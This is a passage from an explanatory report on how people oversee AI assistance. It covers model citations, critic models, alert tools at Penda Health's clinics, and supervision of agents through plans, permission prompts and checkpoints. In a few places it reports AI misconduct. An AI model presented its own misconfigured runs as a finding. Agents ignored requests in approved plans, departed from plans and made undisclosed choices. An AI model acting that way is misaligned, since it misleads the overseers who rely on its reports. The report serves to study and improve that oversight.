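Physicians may also have given too much weight to missing support. In 75 decisions, no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, and either CORA or the physician had been right, but not both. CORA was right in 50 of them. The physicians rejected nearly all of its wrong answers, but also 33 correct ones. An office that wants to improve average accuracy would look at those 33 missed corrections first. If it is more worried about new mistakes in cases that people would have got right alone, it would look at the 15.

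The two resistance rates come from only 23 and 25 decisions. Their 95% confidence intervals are 17% to 53% with perceived support and 79% to 100% without it. The gap is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance, but its size is uncertain.

The researchers also did not assign support at random. They recorded what each physician thought of the citations after the physician had seen CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer persuasive may have read the cited passage more generously, or one who was unsure may have been more willing both to see support and to change their mind. In either case, the citation might not have caused the change. To settle this, Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with a passage that supports the answer, one that only matches its topic, one that contradicts it, or no passage.

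### Why the same aid can help and mislead

Neither study had a group that saw the model's answers without citations, so the effect of the citations themselves is unknown. Still, the difference between the tasks probably matters. The court's questions are mostly about what the file contains. If the question is whether the complaint states the date of the last payment, a sentence from the complaint containing that date answers it.

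A medical text rarely settles a question about a particular patient in the same way. In one of CORA's questions, physicians had to distinguish between two types of rosacea, a skin condition that causes redness of the face. A passage might describe rosacea accurately without helping them do this. Chanda and colleagues argue that an on-topic citation that doesn't establish the answer may be more dangerous than no citation, because it makes the answer look checkable. Physicians in their study could not reliably tell such citations from ones that did establish the answer.

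The court study may have some of the same problem. Worledge and colleagues didn't ask students whether each citation seemed convincing, so their results can't show whether students were worse at resisting wrong recommendations that seemed to have support.

An expense claim can involve both kinds of question. If the model cites the line of a receipt that gives the total, the employee can confirm the amount at a glance. If it approves a dinner by citing the rule that the company pays for meals with clients, the rule is real and relevant but doesn't show that a client was there. The employee should ask whether the passage would be different if the answer were wrong. Chanda and colleagues suggest that the tool indicate whether a source proves the answer or only matches its subject, or that it require an explicit check before anyone changes an answer.

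A model can draw a wrong conclusion from genuine data. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models real tasks from their research organisation, Epoch AI. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer who checked the report against the results would have found that the figures matched. To discover the mistake, the reviewer would also have needed to see the experiment's settings.

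### A second model as critic

A display can show the reviewer possible mistakes in the answer instead of support for it. Another model, or the same one in a new conversation, looks for mistakes and lists them. This could make verification considerably less work, because it is usually easier to check a specific complaint ("the receipt is dated a week after the trip") than to search a whole expense claim for anything that might be wrong.

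OpenAI did the best-known early work on this. OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of its answers, so a rater who misses a mistake ends up rewarding the mistake. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT to find errors in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described them, and then rated several critiques of the code. Because they knew where the bugs were, they could recognise a good critique much more easily. The researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT.

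CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors paid to review code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent around 50 minutes on each review. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred the model-written critiques to the human ones 63% of the time.

The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues found that the more claims a critique contained, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and a false or trivial one. A developer can adjust how many claims a critic makes, but reducing false alarms this way also means missing more bugs.

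Contractors who started from CriticGPT's list of comments, which they could delete, edit or add to, wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone. Their reviews caught about as many problems as CriticGPT did by itself, with fewer invented ones. They mostly deleted bad comments, and less often added comments of their own.

In another test, CriticGPT looked for problems in answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor rated "flawless" answers that badly only 6% of the time. Part of the difference must come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. About three quarters of the critiques were minor, mistaken or unconvincing,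 so a reviewer who accepted every critique would have marked down many good answers.

All of this work used short pieces of code and a model from 2024. Code is an unusually favourable case because a programmer can often confirm a complaint by running a test. There is less evidence that critics help people review other kinds of work. *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026), one of several recent papers about models that review scientific manuscripts, cites research from 2024 and 2026 showing that feedback from a model can influence how peer reviewers revise their reviews. This shows that reviewers respond to a critic, but the revised reviews may be better or worse than the originals.

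Two other papers describe weaknesses that a human reviewer would have to make up for. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two older models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, on papers containing 145 planted errors. When simply asked for a review, both models found only a small fraction of the errors. Adding one sentence that told them to verify the content roughly doubled the number they found. An office would therefore do better to ask its critic to recalculate the total and compare the dates than to ask for general comments.

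Critics may also be poor at judging what matters. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) found that models treat a paper's main text and appendix as a single unit, while human reviewers weigh them differently. The human and model reviews covered different papers from different years, and the researchers didn't check whether the criticisms were valid. Still, a critic that gave a missing cost code the same prominence as a forged receipt could easily distract an employee from the forgery.

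A model is probably worse at checking its own work than another model's. *ACT as Human* (2025) tested models that label data and check the labels, and got better results when a different model did the checking. It cites earlier findings that models tend to favour their own output.

If an office uses the same model to write a report and to compare it with an employee's version, the model's preference for its own draft is weak evidence that the draft is better, because the model may be biased towards its own writing. Using a different model as the critic should reduce this bias, but the two models may still miss the same errors. If both miss a forged receipt, the employee gets a clean report from each and has even less reason to check.

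### Telling the reviewer that an AI gave the answer

Being told who produced an answer can affect how people check it, even when everything else they see is the same. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a proposed score of 5 out of 10 and then gave their own score. The researchers had chosen the proposed score, which was always wrong, but they told some teachers that a colleague had proposed it and the others that an AI had.

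Checking the proposed score took almost no work, because a list on the same page showed which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers, four were correct, so the fair score was 8 and the proposed 5 was too harsh. For others, only one was correct, so the fair score was 2 and the 5 was too generous.

When the proposed score was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.38 points from the fair score if they thought the proposal came from a colleague, and 1.58 points if they thought it came from an AI. That gap is 0.20 points, or about 14%. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, it was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which is the basis for the paper's headline figure of 22%.

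When the score was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. Teachers ended up 1.93 points from the fair score with the human label and 1.81 points with the AI label. The interval for the adjusted difference was wide, from −0.63 to 0.41, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect on harsh scores to teachers' belief that the AI was competent. This explanation is less well supported than the main result, because the teachers rated the grader's ability only after giving their own score, and they rated AI graders as less able than human ones in both situations. The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or described themselves as good with technology. The differences between groups are uncertain, but they give no reason to assume that staff who are comfortable with technology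 will be better at catching its mistakes.

The label mattered less than the proposed score. The proposed 5 was three points from the fair score, and under either label the teachers' scores were still off by about one and a half points on average when the 5 was too harsh, and closer to two when it was too generous. The teachers had everything they needed to find the fair score but didn't fully correct the proposed one. In an office with a similar checklist, the form could ask the employee to tick each condition that a claim meets and work out the decision from the ticks, so that the employee no longer starts from the model's proposed decision.

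## Having the model check the person's work

The roles can also be reversed, so that the employee decides each claim as usual while the model reads the file in the background. The software shows an alert only when the model finds a likely error. The main attraction is that the employee judges the claim independently until an alert appears, because they haven't seen the model's decision. Claims without an alert also take no extra time.

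The drawback is false alarms. In the office example, an alert would appear whenever the model disagreed with the employee, which happens on 30 claims out of 100. The employee is wrong on 20 of these and right on the other 10:

Share of alerts that are useful = risk / (risk + opportunity) = 20/30 = 67%

The share of alerts that are useful falls as the employee gets better. The model flags two thirds of the employee's wrong decisions and one seventh of the right ones. If the employee got 90 of 100 claims right instead of 70 and those two rates stayed the same, about 7 alerts would be useful and 13 would be false. An employee who finds that two alerts in three are false has good reason to stop reading them, which is known as alert fatigue, and will then miss the useful ones too.

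### Designing the alerts

Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has worked on this problem with a tool called AI Consult. Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have less training than physicians but diagnose and prescribe on their own. Every study of AI Consult described here used GPT-4o.

In the first version, from February 2024, officers had to press a button to get advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that officers pressed it in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 of the records and found that in 62% of them the officer changed nothing after seeing the advice.

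The physicians also judged 115 of the outputs (7.8%) to contain harmful advice, and officers followed it at least partly in 67 of those cases (58%). But the tool's advice reduced the risk in only 118 of the 547 records (22%) whose original notes raised a safety concern. These figures probably understate how well officers chose which advice to follow, because when the researchers audited the most serious cases, the output had mostly left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the notes. An officer could "follow" such advice by doing nothing, whereas following good advice meant changing the plan.

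Penda's second version, introduced in January 2025, checks every visit automatically. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda chose when to run the check. If it runs too early, the notes are incomplete and the advice isn't yet useful. Penda first considered running it when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the officer had often explained the next steps and felt awkward about taking them back. The check now runs each time the officer finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on to another.

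The result also has to arrive before the officer acts. Penda cut the average wait to under three seconds, choosing speed over the better answers a slower reasoning model might give on difficult cases. Testing also showed that dismissing one alert triggered a new check of notes the officer was still writing, which could produce a string of inappropriate pop-ups.

Each check returns one of three colours. The last two columns of the table show, for each colour, how often physicians who later read the notes found an error when that was the final colour for the diagnosis or treatment.

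| Colour | What the officer sees | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green: no concerns | A tick | 20.5% | 33.6% |
| Yellow: moderate concern | A bell, which the officer can open or ignore | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Red: serious concern | A pop-up, which the officer must acknowledge | 46.2% | 68.1% |

The colours help identify errors in diagnosis and treatment, but a third of the treatments given a green tick still contained an error, so the tick is weak reassurance. For the choice of laboratory tests and other investigations, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour. Penda added the tick because officers were waiting to see whether an alert would appear. An office that copies this should tell staff that a tick means only that the model found no problem.

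Penda set the threshold for each colour through written instructions and examples for the model. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, get a red alert because so many later decisions depend on them. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have changed the officers' work too much, so Penda relaxed the rule. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that the tool also flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, although Penda doesn't routinely measure blood pressure in children.

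Making officers acknowledge a red alert didn't make them act on it. Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, and ran the tool silently for officers without access for comparison. At first the share was 35% to 40% in both groups. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the officers, and told each officer how their rate compared with others'. The share fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Penda was also making the alerts faster and more reliable around this time, so coaching may not explain the whole drop. Towards the end, the share rose again among the officers who left the most alerts unresolved.

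### Fewer errors in the notes

Korom and colleagues studied this version from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly assigned half the officers in each of 15 clinics to have the tool, and the final groups were 57 officers with it and 49 without. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The paper's total of 39,849 visits is probably a mistake, because its two groups had 20,589 and 18,990 visits, which add up to 39,579. OpenAI's account lists the larger group as 20,859, with two digits swapped, which would give the total of 39,849.

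To count errors, 108 physicians (29 from Kenya) read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They didn't know which officers had the tool, or that the study was about AI. They rated the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a rating of 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main comparison covers visits from 1 March onward, when the coaching began.

Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). They also made 32% fewer errors in taking the history and 10% fewer in choosing investigations. These are relative reductions. The paper also reports one treatment error avoided for every 13.9 visits, which implies that the treatment error rate fell from about 57% to 49%. The same calculation implies that the diagnostic error rate fell from about 35% to 29%. The improvement is substantial,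 but the physicians still found a treatment error in about half the visits by officers who had the tool.

The physicians often disagreed about whether there was an error. Two of them read each of 1,387 visits, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement like this usually makes a real difference harder to detect rather than creating a false one, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

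A bigger concern is that the physicians saw only the notes. By the end of the study, officers with the tool were writing notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for the others, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. The officers with the tool may also have given better care, since their median visit lasted 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0.

Officers also seemed to learn from the alerts. Among those with the tool, the share of visits with at least one part of the record red on its first check fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% among the others. Officers with the tool may have been making better decisions, or learning what to write to avoid an alert.

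Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Of those whose officer had the tool, 3.8% weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the rest. That difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered.

### A trial that followed the patients

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether the tool improved patients' health. Their trial enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned the 103 clinical officers, rather than individual patients, to work with or without the tool (a cluster-randomised design), because an officer might otherwise have remembered an alert about one patient when treating the next.

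The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians judged the reported problems without knowing which officers had the tool.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of patients without one, and an odds ratio compares the odds in the two groups:

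Unadjusted odds ratio = (102/4,591) / (94/4,560) = 1.08

Adjusted odds ratio = 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08)

The first figure suggests slightly more failures with the tool and the second suggests fewer. The adjusted figure allows for differences between clinics and between officers, which can reverse a result. In this invented example, the tool reduces failures by a quarter at both clinics:

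| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 16 of 800 (2%) | 3 of 200 (1.5%) |
| Clinic B | 16 of 200 (8%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 51 of 1,000 (5.1%) |

The tool looks harmful in the bottom row only because most of the patients treated with it were at the clinic where treatment fails more often.

The patients in the real trial were also unevenly spread. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients had an officer with the tool and 401 had one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. Such gaps can easily occur with only about six officers per clinic. If treatment failed more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the unadjusted comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, which fits this explanation. But the 14 estimates aren't independent, because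 the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

The adjusted figure is the better guide, but it doesn't establish a benefit. Its interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase, or from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Penda had also offered the first version of AI Consult since February 2024, so many officers in the comparison group had probably already used it and might have learned from it.

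The panel also reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the researchers found no detectable improvement in particular decisions, such as giving antibiotics for a fever, starting treatment for high blood pressure or referring a malnourished child. Some of these comparisons covered few patients. In an analysis added later, spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, while running the model cost 4 cents.

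### Good alerts that officers didn't follow

The panel judged 91.8% of 1,000 red alerts from the trial to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers fully followed only 19.5% of the 1,000, partly followed 57.3%, and ignored 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's response was unjustified in 71.6% of cases, so relying too little on the alerts seems to have been a much bigger problem here than accepting bad advice.

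An alert can be correct without being worth an interruption. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that the recommendations are rarely wrong but that she finds them helpful about half the time. In one very helpful case, Njeri thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate. She listened to his heart and heard signs of a defect, which a specialist confirmed.

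A correct but unnecessary alert takes up as much attention as a false one. An office testing a checking tool should therefore count how often its alerts improved a decision, as well as how often they were correct.

### Comparing the advice with the patient

A physician who reads only the notes can't see what the officer failed to notice or write down. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having a physician examine the same patients. The study ran at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from January to May 2025, using a language model available at the time.

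A community health worker examined each of 660 patients and wrote a complete plan, including tests and treatment. The model then commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician at the clinic examined the patient independently and provided the treatment. After seeing any test results, the physician compared the health worker's initial and final plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. For 59 patients, academic physicians rated the plans from the written records.

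The health workers took the advice seriously. They changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and the diagnosis for 41%, and said the model had helped them provide better care for 95%. Whether the plans improved depends on who judged them:

| Measure | Original plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Any error, according to the on-site physician (450 patients) | 64% | 63% |
| Any error, according to the on-site physician (59 selected patients) | 93% | 90% |
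| Any error, according to academic physicians (same 59 patients) | 63% | 48% |
| Wrong treatment for the three tested conditions | 7.4% | 7.0% |

Only the academic physicians' ratings show a statistically significant improvement. The 59 patients weren't typical, because the researchers chose cases in which the on-site physician had found serious harm or a large difference between the plans. But both groups judged the same plans, so the selection doesn't explain why the groups disagreed.

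Abaluck and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to patients with high blood pressure. The model often recommended doing more about it, and the academic physicians valued this advice more than the on-site physicians did. The academics had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks, while the on-site physicians had met the patients and may have known that the extra treatment was unlikely to work. We can't tell from the study which group was right.

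The model's instructions described high blood pressure as a low priority, to be mentioned only if there were signs of a severe heart condition. But the sample response in the paper begins by telling the health worker to measure the patient's blood pressure again. A threshold written into a model's instructions therefore needs testing on real cases.

The laboratory results were mixed. After the model's advice, health workers ordered about 30 fewer malaria tests, nearly all of which would have been unnecessary. They also added 27 anaemia tests, of which only one (3.7%) was positive. In the researchers' own broad screening, about 11% were positive, so the model was not good at picking out the patients who needed the test.

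The health workers didn't make up for the model's weaknesses. The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Just over half would have brought the plan closer to the on-site physician's, and about a third would have moved it further away. Health workers followed 37% of the first kind and 34% of the second, so they were barely better than chance at distinguishing the two. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, though, since the physicians ordered a test for only 4 of the 49 patients who turned out to have anaemia.

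Part of the problem was that the model had only the health worker's notes. When the researchers replaced the health worker's description of the patient with the physician's, the model's advice about tests improved, but the model still made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. A model that checks expense claims has the same limitation. If an employee forgot to record that a dinner had six guests, the model may wrongly flag the bill.

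### Better records, better decisions and better health

Ratings of notes and plans describe how someone did the work (a process measure), while treatment failure describes what happened afterwards (an outcome measure). A tool can improve the records without improving the decisions if it only prompts people to write down what they already knew or to add what reviewers like to see. It can also improve decisions without measurably improving health, because many patients recover whatever treatment they get and others get worse despite good care.

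The title of the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* is fair if "decisions" means the diagnoses and plans that the panel rated from the notes. But readers could easily take it as evidence that patients got better, which the trial didn't find.

Researchers still rely on process measures because errors in notes are much more common than bad outcomes. If visits were independent of each other, rating about 1,500 of them would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment errors from 57% to 49%. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the Kenyan trial, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference in patients' health would take about 139,000 people.

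Some outcome measures are also misleading. In the 2025 study, Korom and colleagues found that 7.9% of patients who got inappropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who got only appropriate ones. Patients who wanted an antibiotic may have been satisfied when they got one, even if they didn't need it. A clinic that judged care only by how many patients went elsewhere could reward bad prescribing.

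An office can usually check its decisions more directly than a clinic can. If employees write fuller justifications after the model's alerts, an auditor who reads only the files will probably rate their work higher, even if the office still pays the same invalid claims. The auditor should also check a random sample of claims, including some without an alert, against evidence from outside the files, such as the restaurant's copy of the bill.

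## Supervising an agent through a long task

An agent works through a long series of steps, some of which nobody can reverse, whereas an expense claim involves one decision that an auditor can review later. Suppose the office asks an agent to move three years of expense claims into a new system. It has to read thousands of files, fill in missing cost codes and delete duplicates. It also has to email employees whose receipts are missing, and those emails will have gone out before anyone reviews the result.

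One step also often depends on another. Deleting a claim is right if an identical one exists elsewhere, but a request for permission to delete it doesn't show whether one does. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. Mistakes can also spread. If the agent assumes that any two claims for the same amount on the same day are duplicates, it will delete genuine claims in every folder, and it may never mention the assumption. The full record of such a run is too long for most people to read, so *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitoring software can find important choices an agent made without telling the user.

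A person can step in at six points:

| Point | What it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | Gaps in the request that the agent notices | Gaps it doesn't notice |
| Approval of a plan | A misunderstanding of the task, or a poor approach | Facts that nobody put in the plan, and later departures from it |
| Permission for single actions | A step that is clearly dangerous by itself | Harm that depends on other steps |
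| Interruption | A run that is visibly going wrong | Mistakes that look like normal progress |
| Checkpoints with undo | Errors that later steps would build on | Effects that nobody can undo, such as a sent email |
| Review of the finished work | Faults in the result | Damage done along the way |

Most of the evidence comes from programming. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents, 12 of them at one large technology company. The developers put their effort into setting up the agent, planning with it and reviewing the result, and rarely watched it work. They mostly gave agents small tasks, which made it less risky to leave them unwatched.

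### Before the work starts

Asking a clarifying question is the easiest way to prevent a mistake. The agent might ask whether to delete only exact copies, and the employee can answer in seconds. But *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) cites research showing that language models ask fewer clarifying questions than people do and often leave gaps in a request unresolved. Claude Code, however, stops for clarification more often than people interrupt it, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*.

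Counting an agent's questions doesn't show whether it asks about the right things. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents that operate graphical interfaces. One of them, OpenAI's Operator, asked before sensitive actions such as placing an order, but it frustrated people when it chose between several acceptable options without consulting them.

Many programming agents can also write a plan and wait for approval before changing anything. A plan can reveal a misunderstanding while it is still easy to correct, but only if someone reads it. Of ten software practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed, six skimmed or rushed through plans, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. Even a careful reader can miss a problem. One practitioner described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki.

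Felder and colleagues then built a tool, also called WAYPOINT, that lists a plan's assumptions, decisions and acceptance criteria and lets the developer comment on each. Sixteen developers each planned one software feature with it and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The agents, which ran on the 2026 models Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then carried out all 32 plans without further help.

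| | Ordinary plan mode | WAYPOINT |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise the plan | 8.2 minutes | 18.0 minutes |
| Developers' questions, requests and comments | 54 | 83 |
| Accepted requests that the agent carried out | 11 of 18 | 31 of 33 |
| Average cost of carrying out the plan | $3.29 | $4.15 |

Every result passed the researchers' tests, and so did 16 that the agents produced without any plan, so the extra ten minutes made no difference on that measure. But the tests missed a lot. One agent working from an ordinary plan passed them all even though it built only the server side of the feature and left out the planned web and mobile changes.

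WAYPOINT's clearest benefit was that agents did more of what developers had specifically asked for. The comparison with ordinary plan mode is rough, because the requests differed between the two. Agents in plan mode ignored seven requests, six of which concerned testing, final checks or delivering the work in stages, and a developer could easily miss these omissions. Developers also felt more in control with WAYPOINT, but they scored no better on a quiz about the plan and the code.

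Agents don't always follow an approved plan. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which agents frequently departed from their plans, good plans improved the results, and poor plans were worse than none. But several developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues treated the plan as a faithful account of the work and checked it instead of the code.

### Permission for single actions

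An agent can also ask for approval before each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the usual result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports Anthropic's test of whether people refuse dangerous commands while supervising an agent. The 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a practice environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A classifier that judges each action automatically blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

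Keeping human approval as a second check would have added very little. The automated check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of them (5%). Anthropic used these figures to defend a product decision, and the testers weren't risking their own work. The company doesn't report how often the automated check blocked harmless commands in the experiment. Still, the gap is so wide that better-motivated testers would probably have narrowed it but not closed it.

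In everyday use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This high approval rate is weaker evidence of fatigue, because most commands are harmless. The same users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that they examine a few large decisions more carefully than many small ones. However, rejecting a plan may just be a way to ask for changes.

Another problem is that approval prompts may not show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in the file. *Reframing LLM Agent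 Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that the most common prompts in products show a raw command on a single line, and that these are among the least informative.

Plain wording alone doesn't solve the problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, each described in everyday language. Seven actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

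| Who decides | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The user approves every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model allows some actions and asks about the rest | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The user sets rules in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules covered spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Users could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves during the day. They approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw, more than the other groups did. The study doesn't explain why, but perhaps having set rules made them feel that the screening was already done.

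The model in the second row flagged all seven unrequested actions, but people still approved 46% of them. An automated check that passes doubtful actions to a person is therefore only as reliable as that person's decision. Some approvals were reasonable, though. For example, nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few travellers would mind.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a reviewer who gets tired to show that sending more actions for approval can make the outcome less safe, because each prompt uses up some of the reviewer's attention. The model contains no data from people, but Anthropic's experiment is consistent with it. The office should probably require permission only for steps that are hard to reverse, and word the prompt in plain language, such as "permanently delete 212 claims", rather than as a line of code.

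### Watching and interrupting

A user who doesn't approve each step can watch the agent and stop it if something looks wrong. The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed mostly relied on cues such as an unusually long run to spot problems. Correcting the agent midway often failed, and they had to stop it, rewrite the request and start again. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, human supervision helped against manipulative websites, but people had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and the screen, which narrowed what they noticed and increased their mental load.

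Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has the most data on interruptions. The Decoder reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of the agent's turns compared with about 5% for new users. Both rates can rise together because people who don't approve each action have more need to interrupt when the agent goes wrong.

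The change may have causes other than growing trust. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some users may have taken a while to change the setting. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session while the agent's success on the hardest tasks doubled, so stepping in less may have been the right response to a better agent. None of these figures measures whether people interrupted at the right moments. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default on most of its plans, so many new users no longer start by approving each action.

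### Checkpoints and undo

At a checkpoint, the agent stops so that a person can review the work so far and, if necessary, return to an earlier saved version. In an invented example, the office's task has 100 steps, and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. One wrong step spoils the result:

Chance of success without checks = 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37%

Now the employee reviews the work after every 20 steps. A segment of 20 steps is right 0.99²⁰ = 81.8% of the time and faulty the other 18.2%. The employee catches 80% of faulty segments and has the agent redo them until a segment passes. A faulty segment gets through 20% × 18.2% = 3.6% of the time, so:

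Chance that a segment that passes is right = 81.8 / (81.8 + 3.6) = 95.7%

Chance that all five are right = 0.957⁵ = 80%

Redoing the rejected segments brings the average total to about 117 steps. If the employee checked only at the end and still caught 80% of faulty results, the chance of success would be 74%. That isn't much lower, but the agent would have to redo the entire task after each rejection, for an average of 203 steps. Checkpoints mainly save work in this example, but in practice they may also improve the catch rate, since a fault is probably easier to find among 20 steps than among 100.

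The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the employee never rejects good work, and that the agent keeps redoing a segment until it passes. The first assumption is the most doubtful, because an agent that has misunderstood what a duplicate is will probably make the same mistake on the second attempt, and an employee who missed it once will probably miss it again. If the employee rejected one good segment in ten, the chance of success would drop only to 79%, though the average number of steps would rise to 129. The catch rate affects the chance of success far more. At 25%, the rate of the advised employee in the earlier office example, the five checkpoints would raise the chance of success only to 46%.

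*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) describes research tools, such as Magentic-UI, that let users pause a run, reject a plan or approve particular steps, but points out that these tools don't determine when a user should check. The paper's method calculates which checkpoints minimise the total time, based on the agent's accuracy at each step and the time it takes to check the work, find an error and redo the steps after it. It assumes that people always recognise a faulty result.

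Zhou and colleagues tested checkpoints with 48 people supervising a simulated agent through tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Compared with checking only at the end, checkpoints reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of people preferred them. Nearly all the benefit came from early errors. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. The researchers had planted an error in all but one of each person's seven trials, so checkpoints would save less time with a more reliable agent.

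Checkpoints are much less useful if the agent has already done something irreversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that agents favour drafts, trial runs and recycle bins wherever the task permits. The office's agent could move suspected duplicates to a separate folder and save its emails as drafts. At the next checkpoint, the employee could delete the duplicates and send the emails.

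### Reviewing agent-written code

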